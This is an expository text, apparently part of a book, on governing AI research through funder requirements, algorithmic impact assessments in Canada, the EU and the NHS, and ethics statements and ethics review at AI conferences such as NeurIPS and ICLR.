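The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering in the United States, could apply societal review on a national scale. As a step toward this, Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the agency to revise its instructions by 9 August 2024 so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations where they apply. The NSF's director must evaluate these considerations before an award, but decides how much weight to give them.

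The NSF's requirement is looser than Stanford's. According to the text reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics*, applicants can either describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and how they will reduce them, or state that no foreseeable implications are apparent. Congress left the NSF to decide, with outside advice, what counts as readily foreseeable.

The NSF revised its guide for applicants in May 2024. Its summary of the changes, NSF (2024), cites several other sections of the same Act, including those on foreign funding and the mentoring of students, but not section 10343. On 27 August, 18 days after the deadline, the agency published *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which invited advice on how to carry out the section. The NSF made no commitment to act on the replies and has since archived the request.

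FASEB (2024), a federation of biological research societies, recommended training for researchers that covers ethical and social considerations. The Stanford group proposed asking NSF applicants to discuss possible harm in their "broader impacts" statements, which already explain how the work could benefit society. It also suggested adding one or two suitable reviewers to existing merit panels instead of creating a separate review like its own. That would be cheaper and would let societal risk affect which proposals win, which is not possible under Stanford's process.

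The NSF deferred its next guide after an executive order on the oversight of federal grants, and published a draft replacement for comment in June 2026. According to an NSF presentation (NSF, 2026), the agency planned another round of comments and hoped to issue the final version in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October. In a selective list of the changes, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) covers research security, dangerous experiments with pathogens and the termination of grants, but mentions no general requirement to consider harm to society. By July 2026, almost two years after the deadline, the NSF still appeared not to have put section 10343 into effect.

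The American Institute of Physics reports that the board overseeing the agency has recommended renaming "broader impacts" as "societal benefits". Applicants would hardly expect to discuss harmful impacts under the new name, as they can under the current one.

Scale is an obstacle. The NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Even if it reviewed only the proposals it meant to fund, as the ESR does, it would review about 50 times as many each year as the ESR did in its first five years. Letting applicants declare that they foresee no risk would cut the workload sharply. But in about three-quarters of the seed projects, Stanford's panel found risks that the applicants had missed, so the NSF would need to check at least a sample of those declarations.

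## Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured procedure for identifying, rating and reducing a project's likely effects. The project's own team does most of the work, answering set questions and keeping a written record. Stanford's societal review, by contrast, needs professors to read every proposal, which limits how many projects it can cover. The idea of impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams, before going ahead with them.

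An organisation can apply a questionnaire to hundreds of AI systems at little cost. But the people who fill it in usually want the project to proceed, so its usefulness depends largely on who checks their answers and what happens after a bad result.

### The usual procedure

A team assessing Wisconsin's dropout model before its launch would first describe the system, including its purpose, its data and who would act on the scores. It would then list who would be affected. The list would include students and teachers, and might also include parents, or a school whose reputation suffers because the model gives many of its pupils a red label.

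Next, the team rates the likelihood and severity of each possible harm, often from 1 to 5, and may multiply the two ratings. It might rate a false alarm 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and a leak of disciplinary records 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity. Both harms then score 8, although the team could measure the rate of false alarms from past cohorts and can only guess at the chance of a leak. The ratings also depend on who makes them. A developer may consider a false alarm minor because a counsellor can correct it, while a student whose teachers have come to expect less of them because of one might rate its severity 5.

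The team then chooses measures to reduce the largest risks, and a senior person signs the assessment. In the fullest versions, the organisation publishes it and the team revisits it whenever the system changes.

Three kinds of assessment are common in AI, and they start from different concerns:

| | Data protection | Algorithmic (Canada's version) | Fundamental rights (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
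| Main concern | Risks from using personal data | Effects of automating official decisions | Effects on rights such as non-discrimination |
| Trigger | Data use likely to pose a high risk | A system that makes or supports a decision about a client | First use of certain high-risk AI systems |
| Who completes it | The organisation that controls the data | The federal department | The organisation that uses the system, usually a public body |
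| Who sees it | The regulator, if a high risk remains | The public | The regulator |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection assessments since 2018, including from universities. The assessments cover all risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a careful team would consider discrimination as well as data leaks. But they are required only if the project uses personal data. A model that ranked schools by average test scores might not need an assessment, even though its rankings could lead to less funding for the poorest schools.

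### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government introduced its Algorithmic Impact Assessment in 2019. Departments must complete it for any system, tool or statistical model that they use to make or support an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The rules don't bind universities, so a department that used a university laboratory's model would have to complete the assessment itself.

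In the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55, and those about effects on people and the environment for up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

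Another 41 questions produce a mitigation score of at most 77. Up to 10 of these points are for consulting people, and 67 are for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. The two scores combine under a simple rule:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum (61.6 points), the current score equals the raw score.
- If it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%.

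The current score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. The table pairs the current score ranges with the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None |
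| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell clients in plain language that it is using an automated system. At every level, its duties include getting legal advice, testing and monitoring the system, and giving clients a way to challenge a decision.

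The department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the second version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any expert review before launch. Departments need to do a new assessment after significant changes to a system, but not after security patches, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

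### How a few answers change the level

Suppose a department plans a model that decides which applications for student grants to refuse. With invented scores, its assessment might come out in any of these ways:

| Answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
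| Two risk answers unknown | 83 | 61 | 83 | 49% | II |

In the second row, one extra point takes the mitigation score past 80% and cuts the current score by 13.5. The system drops to Level II, so the department may let it refuse students without a human making the final decision. The first 61 mitigation points had no effect on the level, and any beyond the 62nd would have none either. A team just short of the threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for one more measure, or to describe an existing one more generously.

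The third row follows from the guidance, under which a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the lowest-scoring option. The data questions are worth up to 3.4 points each on average, so two unknown answers could lower the score by about seven points. Unknown answers therefore count as low risk, although a team that doesn't know where its data came from arguably needs more scrutiny. The second assessment reduces the problem, since the team should know more by then, but only if someone notices which answers were guesses.

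Adding up scores for unlike things can also let simple technology and tidy data offset severe effects on people. A system with the highest possible scores for its effects and its type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Real projects will rarely look like this. A better rule would set a minimum level for certain answers, for instance whenever a wrong decision is hard to reverse.

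A department can also earn the 15% deduction without consulting anyone. If it gets all 67 points for the other measures, its mitigation score is 87% of the maximum.

### Missing and thin assessments

Early in the scheme, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that only one assessment was public and that the defence department had not completed one. By April 2024, five years after the directive appeared, there were 18, according to Western News (2024), a publication of Western University in Ontario. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, counted 22 that August.

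The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The figures above look low beside that total, but dividing 22 by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the register came more than a year later and many of its systems need no assessment. Of the registered systems, 86% are for internal use, and many of them, such as a tool that translates memos, would make no decision about a client. To find the true rate, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems the directive covers. The government could make this unnecessary by stating in each entry whether the system has an assessment and, if not, why it doesn't need one.

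Das and colleagues also found that the entries describe the systems' technical capabilities much more fully than the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty they require from staff. They worry that such registers offer "visibility without contestability", in which people can see that a system exists but learn little that would help them dispute its decisions. They studied the register's descriptions rather than the systems in use, so the departments may have better safeguards than the entries describe.

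The published assessments vary in quality. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often completed the early ones, and that nearly half of all those published concern the immigration agency. IT staff understand the software but may know little about the people applying for visas. The government now advises departments to complete the form with a multidisciplinary team, including specialists in diversity and privacy.

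One published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance files, gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, on an older version of the questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review or notify claimants. The rating may well be right, but the department's own answers determined whether anyone else had to check them. An assessment that understates the risk can therefore also remove the requirement for a review that might have caught the mistake.

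### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns impact assessments to "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. Under *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their purpose, in areas such as education, employment and policing. Systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt. Banks and insurers must also complete an assessment for certain systems used to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

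A public school in France that bought a model to predict which students will drop out would probably fall under this rule. It would have to describe how it would use the model, for how long and how often, and which groups the model was likely to affect. It would also have to describe the specific risks to those groups, how people would oversee the model, and what the school would do if harm occurred, including how people could complain. The school could rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case or on one by the developer, but would have to update anything that had changed.

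The school then sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 sets no score above which the school must stop. It also doesn't require the school to wait for the regulator's approval or to consult students or parents. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the article sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny before public bodies deploy a system. On that reading, a country could add the missing steps but would not have to.

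The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, came into force and postponed it to 2 December 2027 because, according to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028, but Article 27 does not cover those systems. If a public authority's system is already on the market or in use before the December 2027 date, and its design doesn't change significantly, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A school that started using a dropout model in November 2027 could therefore label students with it for nearly three years before having to comply.

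The amendment also lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment where it already answers a question. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but these cross-references could narrow it to data protection. The worry is reasonable, because a school can sensibly cite its analysis of how it stores records, but that analysis may not cover teachers expecting less of a student with a red label. The European Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for deployers, and could prevent the problem by including questions that a data protection assessment seldom answers.

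There could also be a gap at an earlier stage, because developers may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, which exempts it from most of the rules. In 2025 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) urged regulators to apply this exemption narrowly and called for clear guidance on rights assessments.

### Exemptions for research

Most AI research falls outside these requirements. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research. A separate exemption covers any research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into use. This exemption also applies to companies, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's preamble justifies the exemptions by the need to respect freedom of science.

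Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that publishing a model may end the Act's research exemption, because a system can be "on the market" even if it is free. They point out that researchers routinely upload models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and that AI conferences encourage this. Losing the exemption would make the researchers responsible for risk management, documentation and security, with fines of up to €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The Act's separate exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems.

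The law does require that the supply happen "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts a model so that others can check its results is not obviously doing business. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that the phrase's meaning is uncertain. If their stricter reading is correct, the Act gives researchers a perverse incentive to keep their models private, because a laboratory that opens its model to outside criticism loses its exemption and takes on the duties of a commercial supplier.

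Even without the exemptions, Article 27 would not cover most of what a research organisation does, because it binds the organisation that uses a system. A public university that buys software to select applicants will have to assess how it affects their rights. The university's computer science department can develop the same kind of software without such an assessment. The department chooses the training data and decides what to predict, and these choices may be fixed years before an admissions office begins its assessment.

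European researchers who use school records may still need a data protection assessment, because the exemptions do not affect data protection law. Projects with EU grants must also go through the ethics appraisal. The largest gap is research that uses no personal data and no public money. A company could train a model on anonymised records in its own laboratory, and neither the Act nor a funder would require it to assess the effects until the model was close to release.

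### An assessment for access to NHS images

A body that controls something researchers need can require an assessment earlier. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a design for such a requirement for England's National Health Service (NHS). Researchers and companies would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using the NHS's planned National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans and other images for training and testing AI.

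The applicants would first work through questions about the possible effects of their project. NHS staff would then filter the applications. The remaining applicants would present their ideas at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment in response. A data access committee would consider the revised assessment when deciding whether to release the images. The NHS would publish the completed assessment, and the team would revisit it as the project changed.

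This design corrects several weaknesses of the Canadian form. Patients would discuss the project while the team could still alter it, and the committee could refuse access. For example, a team planning a tool to detect skin cancer might learn from a patient with dark skin that earlier tools had worked badly for people like them, and could then ask the platform for more suitable images.

The NHS announced a trial in February 2022, but it is unclear whether any applicant completed the process to get images from the platform. The design shows how an assessment could include patients and have consequences, but there are no results to show that it works. It would also reach only researchers who need the NHS's images, since a company with its own collection or a team content with a public dataset could avoid it.

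### Microsoft's template

Microsoft published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in June 2022, together with a guide for completing it. The company's internal standard requires teams to fill in the template when they are defining what a product is for, and to get the necessary approvals before development starts. They must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

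In the template, the team lists each intended use of the system, who has a stake in that use, and how it might benefit or harm them. The team also describes unsupported uses, what would happen if the system failed, and how someone might misuse it. Finally, the team matches the harms with first ideas for reducing them. The template has no overall score.

For a dropout model, the template's most useful feature might be that it treats each use separately. A school could use the same score to offer tutoring or to keep a student out of an advanced class, and a single severity rating would hide the difference. The template also sends some projects, including those that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, to a specialist review office within Microsoft, so a team can't decide the hardest cases alone.

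Because Microsoft's template produces no score, outsiders would find it hard to compare assessments even if they could read them, and teams are not required to publish their answers. Researchers and journalists have been able to find weaknesses in Canada's forms because those are public, but outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's assessments are much better or much worse.

### Evidence that assessments change anything

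Researchers have studied the content of AI impact assessments more than their effects. In 2023, Bernd Stahl and colleagues published a systematic review of 38 assessments and found enough in common to describe a general procedure. A review of the assessments' content cannot show whether completing one leads a team to build a safer system.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a small test with 38 students at an American university. The students took roles such as product manager and worked in teams, each completing one of three existing assessments for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change how the students saw the system's risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for preventing harm. The students also raised concerns about the forms, including whether the exercise would help a team foresee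 and reduce harm.

The result is encouraging, especially compared with the experiment in which reading the ACM code made no detectable difference. But these students had chosen a course on AI and ethics and had no deadline or sales target. Nobody built the systems, so the study could not measure whether an assessment changes a design.

### Closing the principle–practice gap

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that an impact assessment can help close the gap between the ethical principles an organisation publishes and what its staff do, provided it meets six criteria. It should be broad enough to cover all effects on human well-being, specific enough to act on, and adaptable to different projects. It should also continue through the life of the system, come with guidance, and involve the people affected.

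Schiff and colleagues' reasoning is plausible. An assessment requires engineers to find out whom a system affects, while a principle such as "be socially beneficial" gives them no specific task. A shared form can also bring engineers and social scientists into the same discussion, and makes it harder for each group to assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Schiff and colleagues apply a well-being assessment from the engineering association IEEE to the use of AI in restoring forests. This example illustrates how the procedure could work, but does not test whether it changes what organisations do.

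Critics object that teams assess themselves. Stanford's panel often found risks that applicants had missed, even though most applicants were presumably trying to be thorough. Guidance might help a team find more risks, but it won't give the team the knowledge that a patient or a student has, and it is unlikely to overcome a manager's wish to launch on time. Someone outside the team needs to check at least a sample of assessments, including those with low scores.

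Vague scales are easier to fix. Where past data exist, a team can replace "likely" with an error rate. For other harms, it can explain in writing why it considers them serious. Canada's form avoids some vagueness by using fixed questions and published weights, but its thresholds give teams a reason to aim for a particular total. Microsoft's written answers avoid that problem but are harder to compare. An organisation could use fixed questions to decide which projects need close attention, and written analysis to decide what to do about them.

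Schiff and colleagues make participation one of their six criteria, so the absence of affected groups is a failure of existing assessments more than of the proposal. Canada's government gives consultation 10 of 77 mitigation points, and Article 27 does not require consultation. Participation was a serious part of the NHS design, which may be one reason the design was harder to put into practice, since someone has to recruit patients, pay them and explain each project to them.

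The proposal's main weakness is that none of its six criteria covers what happens when an assessment turns out badly. An organisation could meet all of them, learn that its product would harm people, and sell it anyway. Canada does better because a higher impact level requires expert review, a human decision-maker and more senior approval, although no score rules a system out. An assessment's findings can change what happens to a project only if someone with the power to delay or cancel it has to respond to them.

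Canada could find out with fairly little effort whether its assessments make a difference. Departments already complete the form twice, at the design stage and again before launch, but they only have to publish the second version. If they published both, researchers could see which risks were rated lower the second time and ask the teams whether they had changed the system or only their answers.

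## Impact statements, checklists and ethics flags at AI conferences

An AI researcher who uses public data and needs no grant can avoid ethics committees, funders and impact assessments, but still has to satisfy peer reviewers to publish at a major conference. Conference papers count for more than journal articles in most AI careers, so researchers have a strong reason to do what reviewers ask. Since 2020 the largest conferences have used peer review to ask authors how their work might affect society, but they have very rarely rejected a paper over the answer.

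### The 2018 proposal

In March 2018, twelve computer scientists from ACM's Future of Computing Academy complained in a blog post that researchers in their field advertised the benefits of their work and ignored its harms. In the post, since archived as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), they proposed that peer reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

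As a simple first test of "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. Authors would have to give the harm more than a passing mention and cite evidence, as they do for other claims. For example, a team that built a device to help disabled people manage without a paid assistant would have to discuss the assistant's lost job and the user's loss of companionship as well as the savings.

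Hecht and colleagues thought rigorous papers should still be published even if they seemed likely to do more harm than good. But they wanted reviewers of public grant applications to be very critical of such projects, and thought researchers who kept choosing them should find it harder to get jobs and promotions. That last idea seems riskier than rejecting papers, because a conference has some procedure for judging a paper and hearing the authors' reply, whereas a hiring committee can hold a choice of topic against someone without telling them.

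When critics objected that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, some proponents of impact statements replied that authors already predict its benefits. They expected some authors to copy standard phrases, but considered even that better than saying nothing.

### What NeurIPS authors wrote in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, adopted much of the proposal in 2020. Every paper had to include a broader impact statement on its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply. The organisers were unclear about the grounds for rejection. They said on their question-and-answer page that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but warned in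 their call for papers that papers could be rejected "for ethical considerations".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and recorded the topics:

| Topic | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
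| Privacy | 19% |
| Ability to generalise | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including fake content | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Several of these are qualities that engineers try to improve anyway. Authors often presented efficiency as a benefit without explaining who would gain from it. Even "bias" could be ambiguous. One team warned that a failure of its method for cleaning up images could cause biases in later systems, but did not say whether it meant discrimination or ordinary statistical error. Some statements listed only benefits, and others added one caveat at the end, such as a remark that armies could use any method of this kind.

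*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with the rate reaching 25% for papers on theory but only 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, compared with 265 in papers on health.

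Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They call this a crude measure, and it may understate the tilt towards benefits, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit without using any such word.

Many authors put little effort into their impact statements. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. But the longest statement, for OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

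The first year of impact statements is an unfair test of the idea, because authors had few examples to follow and had already finished much of the research. They may also have lacked the necessary skills. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects in a grant application. None discussed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they felt out of their depth. The few who had looked beyond minor risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

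### From statement to checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on responsible research. Authors had to answer whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, along with questions on matters such as reproducibility. In new ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) also asked authors to comment on whether their data contained personal information or could reinforce bias. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Any discussion of harm now counted toward the page limit, but every paper got an extra page.

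Most authors stopped writing an impact statement once it was no longer compulsory. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9% of them, compared with the roughly 90% that had included a real statement the year before. Statements in the body of a paper were also slightly shorter than in 2020, with a median of 113 words.

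Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the statements closely. More than a third discussed benefits, although NeurIPS now asked specifically about harms. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five described one the authors had already put into practice. Many authors left the problem to users of their method, advising "caution" or "care" without explaining what that would involve.

Research on AI and music shows a similar difference between optional and compulsory statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that when ISMIR, a leading music technology conference, offered an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, only 37 of 133 papers used it, and six of those reported only ethics committee approval. Another conference, NIME, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most of these statements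 dealt with funding, conflicts of interest and consent, the subjects listed in NIME's instructions, so a requirement seems to get authors to write a statement but not to address subjects they aren't asked about.

Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen contained an ethics statement, but only two discussed copyright infringement. At ISMIR, by contrast, 13 of the 29 statements that discussed any ethical implications mentioned it. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of raising the subject, which is plausible because an admission in a paper could be awkward in court. However, the researchers chose some of the 25 papers themselves, so the sample may not be typical.

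By 2026 the main AI conferences had settled on different combinations of these measures. The table includes the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology.

| Conference | What authors provide | How it deals with societal impact |
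|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A compulsory checklist | One question among many; authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why |
| ICML | A compulsory impact statement | Authors who see nothing to highlight may use a standard sentence |
| ICLR | An optional ethics statement | Authors decide whether to discuss it, but must follow a code of ethics |
| ACL | A compulsory checklist and section on limitations | The checklist includes a question about risks; a separate ethics section is optional |

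Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to copy stock phrases into their impact statements, and ICML officially allows this by providing a standard sentence. The sentence saves time for researchers working on abstract mathematics, but a face-recognition paper can also use it unless a reviewer objects. At all four conferences, reviewers can object by flagging a paper for ethics review.

### One flagged paper, from reviewer to decision

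*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when someone flagged a submission for ethical concerns. Such a submission might, for example, have presented a new method for predicting school dropout that had been tested on real students' records.

First, one of the paper's ordinary reviewers would tick a box on the review form and choose the areas of concern, such as privacy or discrimination. An algorithm would then assign the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise from a pool of 105. They might ask for the model's error rates by race, or a paragraph on how schools could misuse its scores. The authors could reply, but they would already have seen their technical scores and might know that the paper was likely to be rejected anyway.

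The area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighed the ethics and technical reviews together. The most serious cases went to the conference's chairs, who could reject a paper or accept it on condition that the authors made specific changes. According to Liu and colleagues, no one checked that authors had made changes unless acceptance was conditional on them. An author whose paper was accepted outright could therefore promise a change and not make it.

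Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because there was not enough time to make the necessary changes.

Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found no issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. A late keyword search found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets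 that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

Flagging remained unreliable the following year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers gave no explanation for more than 112 flags, partly because the form had no space for one.

The separate track for new datasets had more serious problems. Reviewers flagged 81 papers, and ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31, often involving consent, privacy or data copied from websites. In four cases the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance. Reviewers can confirm these problems more easily than they can predict harms to society, because they can check whether the authors had permission to use the data.

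In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8%, according to NeurIPS (2023). The share in the datasets track fell from 25% to 11%, which the organisers welcomed as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that the fall may reflect changes in the reviewers more than in the papers.

Rejections on ethical grounds are also rare in language technology. In 2021 ACL's North American conference (NAACL) accepted seven papers conditionally after ethics review and eventually rejected one, according to *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (NAACL, 2021). Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects, ethics committee approval and websites' terms of service. These mainly address harms from the research process and have little to do with the societal impact that Hecht and colleagues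 had in mind.

### What authors do after a rejection

Authors usually revise rejected papers and submit them to another conference. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed flagged papers through this process to see whether the flags had changed the research. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

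Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers with ethics flags. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though ICLR also received far more papers by then. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. To find later versions of these, they searched a database of research papers by title, authors and key terms, since authors often rename a paper or change its scope. They read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

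For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. If the only revision to the dropout paper were a sentence admitting that the model might be unfair, that would count as a change of wording. Testing the error rates for each racial group would be a change of method, and restricting who could download the students' records would be a change of procedure.

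| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that could be observed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors had left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. In the other 76, they had made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests, or obtaining consent.

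Nishi and colleagues then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. An author preparing a resubmission therefore had good reason to work on the technical complaints first, since the next reviewers might not mention ethics.

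Of the 25 researchers invited to an interview, three accepted. One described peer reviews as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had accepted several criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data, but had also cut a disputed part of the work because computer scientists disliked it. This researcher called review "an editorial process". The third had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers cannot represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

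### How far to trust the 17%

The study is the best evidence so far on the effect of ethics flags, because it compares what authors did with what reviewers wanted. But its 17% figure does not measure the overall effect of ethics review, and there are reasons to think it could understate or overstate that effect.

Some flags are mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers cleared about 35% of the flagged papers. If ICLR's flags were equally unreliable, about 155 of its 446 flagged papers needed no change, and the share of justified flags that led to a real change could be as high as 26%.

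A change of wording can also be what a reviewer wanted. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. Two-thirds recommended adding material to the paper, often a fuller discussion of a risk, and only six recommended removing anything. Some of the 153 authors who mainly changed their wording may have done all that their reviewers asked. Such changes do not redirect research, as Nishi and colleagues rightly point out, but many reviewers were not trying to do that.

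The missing papers could matter more. More than 1,400 of the rejected or withdrawn papers had no confirmed resubmission. If a flag led some authors to give up a harmful project, the study missed the flag's greatest success, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors still had to answer to reviewers. At NeurIPS in 2021, all eight conditionally accepted papers were revised as required.

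But some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway, since authors often add tests between submissions and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. The coding also involved judgement. The four researchers who did it met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. A comparison with similar unflagged papers, coded by people who didn't know which papers had flags, would give a better estimate of the flags' effect.

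### Review at the end of the work

By the time reviewers read a paper, the researchers have chosen the question, collected the data and trained the model. An ethics flag can still improve how the researchers release the data or describe the risks, but changing the dataset may mean repeating months of work. Even the thorough GPT-3 statement described a finished model that OpenAI had opened to outside developers months before the conference. Bernstein and colleagues attached Stanford's review to grants partly for this reason.

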